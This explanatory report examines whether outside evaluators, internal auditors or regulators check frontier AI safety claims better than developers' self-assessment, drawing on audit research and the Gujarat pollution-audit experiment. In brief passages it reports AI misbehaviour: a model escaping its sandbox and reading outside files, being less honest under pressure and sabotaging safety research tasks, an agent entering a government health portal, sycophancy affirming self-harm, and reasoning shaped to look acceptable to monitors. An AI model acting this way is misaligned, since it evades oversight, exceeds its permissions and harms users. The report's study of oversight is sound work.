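# Regulators' Direct Access to AI Safety Evidence, and Third-Party Evaluation versus Self-Assessment

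## Who can check a developer's safety claims

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, write up the results and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop examined what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper. They wrote that regulators should evaluate the critical safety evidence directly, with support from third-party evaluators, and described third-party evaluation as "consistently proven higher quality than self- or second-party evaluations across industries".

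That principle contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is a finding that people outside the developer evaluate its models better than the developer does. The second is a proposal that the regulator examine the evidence directly instead of relying on somebody's summary. A regulator might reasonably rely on outside evaluators' reports if their work is excellent, but it has more reason to examine the raw material if they do no better than the developer's own staff.

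In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders with deep access to confidential material to check developers, but they want private auditors to do this rather than government agencies. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster than agencies, and that leaving the work to government would concentrate power and make politically motivated investigations more likely.

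Stein and Dunlop think direct access matters most where standards are unclear and audits are therefore exploratory. Presumably this is because a regulator can learn very little from an auditor's conclusion alone if nobody has agreed what the auditor should look for. Dunlop added in Hendrix's *An FDA for AI?* (2023), an interview with both men, that the FDA built its own expertise by handling evidence at the point of approval.

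The summary of *Safe before sale* praises third-party evaluation in general, but the body of the paper says that self-assessment and contracted auditing have proved worse than "accredited third-party or governmental audits". The word "accredited" makes the second claim much narrower, because it limits third parties to those that someone has vetted. The paper cites four works in support, none of them about frontier models: a review of research on auditors' independence, a study of how competition corrupts business practices, a 1992 article on public-sector audits, and a paper on accountability for algorithms in government agencies.

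### What a safety claim rests on

Stein and Dunlop wrote about "foundation models", general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They avoided the word "frontier" because, as Stein told Hendrix, the frontier keeps moving. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best current system on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier model, then, is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, and it can stop being one without being changed, as GPT-4 did long ago. The developer is the company that trains the model.

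Suppose a developer claims that its model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack." This could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but its refusal training and filters keep it from helping. To test for the skill, testers need a version that does not refuse, since a refusal and a failure both score zero. Brundage and colleagues list such low-mitigation versions among the things an auditor may need. Testing the safeguards involves trying to trick the version that customers get.

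Now suppose the developer reports that the model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which version the staff tested, how long they let it run, what tools it had, what counted as a solution, or where the developer had set the threshold for "serious". Answering these questions requires the safety evidence, which includes the exercises and prompts, the scoring rules, the raw logs, the model itself, records of its training, descriptions of the safeguards, and reports of any incident in which somebody got help with hacking from the model. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

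Even a complete set of logs would not prove a claim that something "cannot" happen, because a single successful attack would refute it, however many had failed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said more broadly in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings where the model was tested. Checking such a claim therefore partly means judging how hard the testers tried, which is one reason it matters who they were.

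Real claims often concern conduct as well as skill. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them Apollo Research. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims about models working against their developer:

- training did not reward it;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- no model has tried it during use inside the company;
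- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Establishing what a model did inside the company requires the company's records, because questioning the model from outside can't settle it. Evaluators with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the model's written-out reasoning. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

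### First, second and third parties

In a first-party evaluation, or self-assessment, a developer evaluates its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor evaluates the model for the developer and on the developer's terms. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body evaluates the model and controls its own methods and conclusions, regardless of who pays.

Under these definitions, control separates a third party from a second party, but other papers make the distinction differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow an older auditing convention in which the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency checking software it is about to buy. They count an ostensibly independent body hired to do an audit as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) denies that status to anyone who has a contract with the developer,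 so the big accountancy firms are second parties when they audit a client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) does not use "second party". It calls auditors hired by the company "external" and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would not call the same person external.

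The choice of term affects whether evidence counts for or against the 2023 claim. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Because the developer hires that auditor, *Addressing the regulatory gap* would class it as a second party. If a study found that auditors go easy on the companies that pick and pay them, a reader who calls those auditors second parties would count it in favour of Stein and Dunlop, while a reader who calls them third parties would count it against. Stein and Dunlop write of "second-party contracted auditing", which suggests that they would count it in favour.

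Control is a difficult dividing line to use because outsiders can't easily see who controls the conclusions. That depends on the terms of the contract, not just on whether one exists, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to confidential material under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

In an evaluation, testers typically give a model questions or scenarios, analyse what it does, and get a result such as 3 out of 40.

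An audit compares a company's claims or practices with a stated standard and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. The standard may be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Someone auditing the cyberattack claim might run no new exercises and instead check that staff ran the tests promised in the framework, that they used the right version of the model, and that the claim follows from the scores.

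In an inspection, a public authority uses legal powers to examine a company, which cannot refuse to hand over evidence such as hacking logs. Charnock and colleagues point out that US law provides for such inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

In practice, these activities and the terms for them overlap. An inspector can run an evaluation, and an auditor can build on one that the developer ran. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, treats audits and red-teaming as forms of independent evaluation and suggests that outsiders could spend much of their effort verifying the company's internal assessments.

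Stein and Dunlop want regulators to examine the underlying evidence directly and to run or repeat tests themselves. Legal power does not guarantee this. An inspector may use her powers only to collect the developer's own summary, in which case she is still taking the developer's word. A public body can also study a model closely without the power to compel anyone.

### Some awkward cases

A developer may hire a firm to red-team its model, which means attacking it as a bad actor would in order to find faults. The firm is a third party if it decides what to try and what to conclude, even though the developer pays it. If the developer instead chooses the targets, sets the number of days and owns the report, the firm is a second party. Raji and colleagues warn that a company can also manipulate a consultant's work when it handles publication itself. They cite the conflicted reporting on an audit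 of HireVue's AI hiring tool, which the consultancy ORCAA did for the company.

Even a non-profit that takes no money from developers depends on them for access to the model. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the developer controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them. That seems right about access but a little too strong otherwise, because an unpaid evaluator can turn down bad terms without losing income, though it then has no model to examine.

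A company's internal audit department may have had no part in building the model, in which case *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) would class it as a second party, because the paper defines a first-party audit as one by a member of the development team. But the department's staff work for the developer, and the developer decides which of their findings outsiders see. Its audits therefore belong with self-assessment, though they are better than a product team's assessment of its own work.

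An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. The term describes only this access, so an embedded evaluator could be a second party or a third party, depending on who funds the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, while non-profits in the pilots under discussion would bring their own funding.

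Testing by government institutes is easily mistaken for inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then addressed. Both are public bodies and neither works for the developer. But where they test by agreement, the developer could have refused, so the test is a third-party evaluation. In 2023, when the British institute had just secured early access to models, Dunlop also complained to Hendrix that the arrangement left the institute to find dangers, when developers should have to show that their models are safe.

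A reader cannot tell from the label "third party" who paid for an evaluation, who chose the evaluator or who may publish the findings, and these vary separately. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their embedded reviews. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Non-profit evaluators also accept limits on publication. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its internal monitoring in 2026 and agreed to publish only a broad summary. A commercial auditor that is free to publish could tell the public more than a non-profit bound by such an agreement.

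### What the argument needs

For the 2023 principle to hold, five things have to be true.

1. Self-assessment is unreliable. This does not require developers to lie. It is enough that their staff miss things, or that a launch date colours how they read a borderline score. If developers' own tests were dependable, outsiders would mostly add cost.

2. Outsiders do better. This does not follow from the unreliability of self-assessment. An outsider with two weeks and black-box access may miss more than a conflicted insider who knows the model well. "Consistently proven" refers to this premise, and only evidence can settle it.

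3. They do better under conditions that governments and developers can actually meet. Perhaps outsiders outperform only when the company neither picks nor pays them, or only when they can see everything. Then the evidence supports those conditions, and an outsider who works without them cannot borrow the credit.

4. The same holds for frontier AI. A financial auditor works to established standards. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Independence can make a measurement more honest without making it any more accurate.

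5. Legislatures can give regulators the access, powers and capacity to examine the evidence. The first four premises could all hold and still leave a regulator with no right to the logs, or with nobody on the staff who can read them. It would then depend on somebody else's summary again, and the case for leaving the work to private auditors would look much stronger.

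## The case for self-assessment and the case against it

Stein and Dunlop's principle depends on developers' own assessments being unreliable. A serious objection from developers is that nobody else can test a frontier model as well as the people who built it.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors and where they think outsiders help. The Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems and how they developed them.

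The developer's staff might know that a tool crashed in a dozen of the runs when the model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises, or that last month's version solved nine. An outsider has to discover such things. Staff can also test a model during training and change course if they find something alarming, whereas an outsider who first sees the model just before release can do little more than object.

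Outside testing also takes a lot of time and computing power when it repeats a developer's tests in full, and the Forum reports that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. Few people are skilled both at drawing out a model's abilities and in a field such as virology.

Sharing safety evidence also risks exposing secrets, some of them dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards could do harm if evaluators misused or leaked them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that facts about how a company uses its models internally could help its competitors, and could help attackers or a misaligned model get past the company's safeguards. They propose publishing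 summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This deals well with the objection to publishing but less well with the objection to sharing, since every additional organisation that holds a secret could leak it.

The Forum does see uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. (The last is closer to second-party evaluation, because the outsiders are designing tests for the developer's internal use.) The Forum thinks outside assessment is most valuable when a model approaches or passes a danger threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is classified. It lets the developer decide when to call outsiders in and how much to show them.

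According to the Forum's paper, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as errors in how staff ran the test, biased scoring, or results that shift with small changes of wording. This counts against the defence of self-assessment, because insiders had missed these problems despite knowing the system better.

The developer could share most of its advantages. It has access and computing power because it owns the model, and it could give an evaluator both, though familiarity with the system is harder to share. These advantages are therefore good reasons for developers to test their own models, which Stein and Dunlop don't dispute, but weaker reasons for everyone else to accept the results unchecked.

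### An internal auditor who reports to the board

A company can also separate the staff who check from the staff who build. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI companies adopt an arrangement standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors examine the company's controls and report directly to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. A chief audit executive proposes what to audit, and the board approves the plan.

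The auditors could work at three levels:

- the model, including whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can really do;
- the systems around it, such as monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights;
- governance, meaning who can approve a release, who can stop one, and whether they follow the safety framework.

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but a company can look well run on paper while its controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 but left known security holes unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

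In-house auditors can see the most sensitive material without any of it leaving the company, and they stay long enough to check whether managers made the fixes they promised. The obvious weakness is that the company is assessing itself, which Gomez and colleagues call "marking one's own homework". If it recruits auditors from its safety team, they may even audit controls they recently designed, unless the company requires a waiting period first.

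Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a mixed arrangement, in which the chief audit executive stays inside the company and brings in outside specialists. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR largely dependent on Anthropic's own account.

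Speed is another difficulty. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. They suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks for urgent problems.

An internal auditor would be useful because it would make it harder for a product manager to keep a bad result from the board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to report to the board, or an equivalent body, on whether their risk management is adequate. But the board may want to launch the product as much as the product manager does.

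### When it pays to shade a report

The case against self-assessment starts with the developer, which gains from a favourable result, chooses the test, and decides what to publish.

The choice of test matters a great deal because a weak test of a dangerous ability tends to make a model look safer than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Each of these shortfalls tends to lower the score. Carelessness and a developer's self-interest therefore bias the result in the same direction, which is unusual. Careless accounting errors, for example, are about as likely to understate profits as to overstate them.

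The developer may also decide what counts as a bad score after seeing its own results. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

A small model shows when a developer would gain from shading a report, by which is meant anything from leaving out a bad run to describing a worrying score as reassuring. Let b be the benefit to the developer from shading, p the chance that somebody detects it, and L the developer's loss if they do. Shading pays when

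b > p × L

Suppose an honest report would delay a launch and cost the developer $40 million (b), while being caught shading the report would cost it $500 million in fines and lost customers (L). If the chance of detection (p) is 2%, the expected loss is only $10 million, so shading pays. It stops paying once p rises above 8%, which is b divided by L. The table shows four cases with invented numbers.

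| Who checks the report | p | L | p × L | Does shading pay when b is $40m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | 2% | $500m | $10m | Yes |
| An evaluator with two weeks of black-box access | 5% | $500m | $25m | Yes |
| An evaluator who reads the raw logs and repeats tests | 20% | $500m | $100m | No |
| The same evaluator, who may tell only the developer | 20% | $100m | $20m | Yes |

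An outside checker mainly changes p, and how much depends on what the checker can see. The checker doesn't need to repeat everything. If back-checks always exposed shading, back-checking a random one in five reports would be enough to make p 20%. Researchers used back-checks in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Legislators can raise L by setting larger penalties, but penalties are a poor substitute for detection when detection is rare. With p at 2%, L would have to exceed $2 billion before honest reporting became more profitable. In the last row L is smaller because the evaluator can't tell the public or a regulator, so a developer that is found out faces little more than an awkward correction. A regulator that ran its own tests and based its decision on them would reduce b instead, since a developer gains little by slanting a report that nobody relies on.

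Developers could fairly object that p is never zero, because employees leak, rivals repeat published tests, and users eventually discover what a model can do. They could add that a reputation for honesty is worth a lot to a company that sells to banks and governments. Both points make shading less attractive. However, L includes only what the developer would lose. If a dangerous model harms strangers who never learn where the harm came from, L doesn't include their losses.

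The model also assumes that someone at the company knows the report is slanted and weighs the odds, but bad reports often come about in other ways.

### What developers' reports leave out

Developers publish model reports, also called system cards, describing how they tested a new model and what they found. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in the spring of 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time.

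They judged the reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers, for example, how many questions a test contained, how human experts scored on it, and which version of the model was tested. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

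The checklist has 23 criteria, counting each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, as one. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully. No single report met nearly as many for any one test. OpenAI's best result was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question from a test, full details of how staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because if a developer doesn't say what result would have counted as dangerous, a reader can't tell whether the test could have produced one.

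An example from Reed and colleagues shows how much an omission can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When the researchers added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had said which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so the choice looks honest, though it hid a real difference.

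The study is small and covers one type of test for one type of danger. The three researchers also helped write the standard, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. Even a good score wouldn't have shown that the tests were good. As *Evaluation Cards* (2026) notes about its own completeness scores, a complete report shows that the developer documented a test well, but the test may still be poor.

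Later work found similar gaps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that this is a general pattern, and that the more consequential a claim is, the harder it is for others to reproduce the evidence.

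The Simula researchers also object to what Anthropic's card emphasizes. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic reported this beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They credit Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about whether test answers had leaked into its training data.

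Developers often publish no safety report for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers judged that 13 had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

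It is unclear whether reporting is getting better or worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on openness about many subjects besides safety, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The five Frontier Model Forum companies named earlier all scored in the middle, which the index attributes to companies wanting to avoid coming last but having little reason to stand out.

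Developers' accounts of their own rules have gaps too. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each developer's announcement or changelog identified the material changes. For 64% of the changes, developers did not identify both what had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30% if naming the general area of a change is enough. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

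These figures need some caution because one of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, Zhu alone reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person coded the material independently. Anthropic has shown that the problem is easy to fix by publishing a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 of its framework.

### Incidents that the developer sees first

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

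The two delays have different explanations. Between June and August, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so a duty to report couldn't have helped. It needed better monitoring. From August OpenAI did know, and it took between ten days and about six weeks to tell the government. It may have spent that time investigating, taking legal advice or hoping to avoid embarrassment, and the dates alone don't show which. A fixed reporting deadline would shorten this second delay whatever the reason.

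Developers have also voluntarily disclosed unflattering information. Anthropic reported that during external testing its model Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity and said it disclosed it for transparency. It also wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a list of corrections, one of which removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

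In 2026 OpenAI published a disclosure about its own training, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites. Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) is training that rewards a model for good outputs. Grading the written reasoning can teach a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

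In the terms of the model, the sandbox case is weak evidence of candour, because an outside partner had seen the incident and p was already high. The training mistake is better evidence, because OpenAI published it even though outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it. Still, nobody can calculate from such cases how often developers report their mistakes, since the unreported ones can't be counted.

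### Concealment, motivated reasoning and honest error

A misleading safety report can come from deliberate concealment, motivated reasoning or honest error, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Deliberate concealment means that someone knows about a bad result and hides it. The b, p and L model describes this case, and the remedies are those that raise p and L: access to the original logs, back-checks, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties. None of the studies described above establishes that a developer deliberately hid a dangerous result, and they could hardly have done so, because they all relied on published documents.

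Motivated reasoning is harder to deter, because the people doing it believe what they write. A team that has worked for months towards a launch may look at a borderline score, remember reasons why the test was too harsh, and conclude that the model is safe. A bigger fine won't change that conclusion. It helps more to write down the threshold before the test and to have someone with no stake in the launch interpret the result. STREAM also asks developers to report any notable internal disagreement about what the results mean.

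Zhu found that the staff who write changelogs left out bad changes more often than good ones. If they were just overlooking things, they should miss both about equally often, so the pattern fits concealment or motivated reasoning better than oversight. The Simula researchers' complaint about Mythos 5 fits motivated reasoning best, since Anthropic published the unwelcome number and then described it too favorably.

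Self-assessment can fail even when a developer has no motive to mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had run every planned test and reported every score accurately would also have missed the problem, because detecting it required a different test.

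Outsiders can supply different tests only if they know what the developer has already tried. Without the details missing from model reports, they may repeat the developer's mistake. Penalizing developers for every result that later proved wrong, including honest mistakes, would give them a reason to run fewer tests and keep fewer records.

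## What studies of other industries found

Self-assessment has serious faults, but outside evaluators may do no better. Stein and Dunlop, who used the phrase "consistently proven", believed that evidence from other industries had settled the question.

### The sources behind the claim

Stein and Dunlop make the argument in one paragraph of the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper and cite four works for it. The broadest, Tepalagul and Lin's *Auditor Independence and Audit Quality* (2015), reviews research published in nine leading journals between 1976 and 2013. It covers four threats to an auditor's independence: reliance on a client for income, sales of other services to that client, a long relationship, and ties between the client and the audit firm. Tepalagul and Lin found the evidence mixed. This research compares outside auditors with one another, so even a clear result would not have shown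 whether they do better than a company's own staff.

The other three works, including Bennett and colleagues' study of vehicle-testing stations that compete for customers, don't fill that gap. None of the four compares companies' self-assessments with outsiders' assessments of the same companies.

Under their next principle, on independence, Stein and Dunlop also claim there is proof that oversight finds more risks, and more serious ones, when it doesn't depend on industry for money or expertise. One of the two works they cite supports this. Causholli and colleagues found that financial audits were of lower quality where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor later. The other, Jamal and Sunder's *Is mandated independence necessary for audit quality?* (2011), is an odd choice. It describes a field experiment with companies that grade baseball cards, and they were asking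 whether auditors' independence matters as much as people think, compared with their competence, price and service.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, would have been a better source for the claim about quality. Stein and Dunlop drew on it when they compared ways of overseeing new technologies, but they didn't cite it for that claim. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems for products and services including toys, organic food, company accounts and nursing homes, and collected studies of which features make audits work. They concluded that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor examines, and faces few consequences afterwards.

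### What counts as a better audit

Stein and Dunlop don't define "quality", and the studies measure at least three different things under that name.

An audit can be better because it is more accurate, but researchers can seldom measure accuracy because they would need to know the truth independently of the auditor. An audit can also be better because it reports more problems, or more serious ones. This is much easier to measure, and it seems closest to what Stein and Dunlop meant by discovering more, and more significant, risks. But an auditor who failed every company would report many problems without being accurate. Finally, an audit can be better because it leads to less harm, which requires somebody to act on its findings.

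An evaluation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises, and an outside evaluator reports 9. The outside evaluator found more successes, but if she counted half-finished attacks, the developer's figure may be closer to the truth. If the developer releases the model unchanged, neither evaluation has made anyone safer.

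Independent evaluators can still be inaccurate. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and more consistent. Those inspectors needed more skill and clearer standards, which changing who paid them would not have provided.

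### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, because researchers there could measure both accuracy and harm. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of the plants they studied, chosen at random.

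Under the usual system, which the High Court of Gujarat introduced in 1996, each highly polluting plant hires and pays an audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator certifies the audit teams and reviews their certificates every two years. A team may audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates.

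The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some said they could get a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

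1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
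4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the measurements didn't affect their pay.

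#### Reported and measured pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but back-checkers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean. Only 19% of the back-checkers' readings fell in that range.

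The auditors' readings clustered below the limit because the auditors were making numbers up. Duflo and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Plants might have spent just enough on pollution control to meet the limit, or officials might have picked a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case the back-checkers' readings should also have clustered below the limit, and they didn't.

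Auditors working under the new rules were far more truthful, though not completely.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passing readings in auditors' reports over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, all pollutants | −0.30 | −0.09 |

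The last row is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. A negative number means auditors reported less pollution than the back-checkers found. The new rules reduced this underreporting by about 70%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. Within these firms, the estimated improvement in the gap with the back-checks is smaller and could be due to chance. Since a firm has the same staff and equipment at both kinds of plant, the difference in its reports must come mainly from the rules, rather than from honest firms volunteering for the new system while dishonest ones stayed away. In terms of the b, p and L model, the new rules raised the chance of detection and reduced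 what an auditor could gain from a lenient report.

#### Actual emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Plants that had been slightly over the limit mostly stayed there, while the dirtiest plants cleaned up. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports therefore changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to face these penalties. Where a regulator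 ignored even the worst results, the same reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Much of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real, such as the plants' past violations. They also estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The two-year experiment was too short to show whether auditors would eventually have found ways to collude with the back-checkers.

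#### Why nobody can say which change worked

Each plant under the new rules got all four changes, so comparing the two groups measures only the combined effect. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed to give different plants different combinations, such as random assignment without back-checks, or back-checks with the old pay. Testing all sixteen combinations would have left about 30 plants for each, too few to measure the effects reliably.

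The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would pay for the lenient ones. If auditors received higher fees but nobody checked their work, they could go on inventing readings. Back-checks would do little if auditors still won business through a reputation for leniency.

The data suggest that both pay for accuracy and back-checks mattered. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also began reporting more accurately at such plants. But neither finding comes from random assignment, and something else that changed at the start of 2010 could explain that year's jump. A government that adopted only a central fund, for example, couldn't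 cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

#### What the experiment compared

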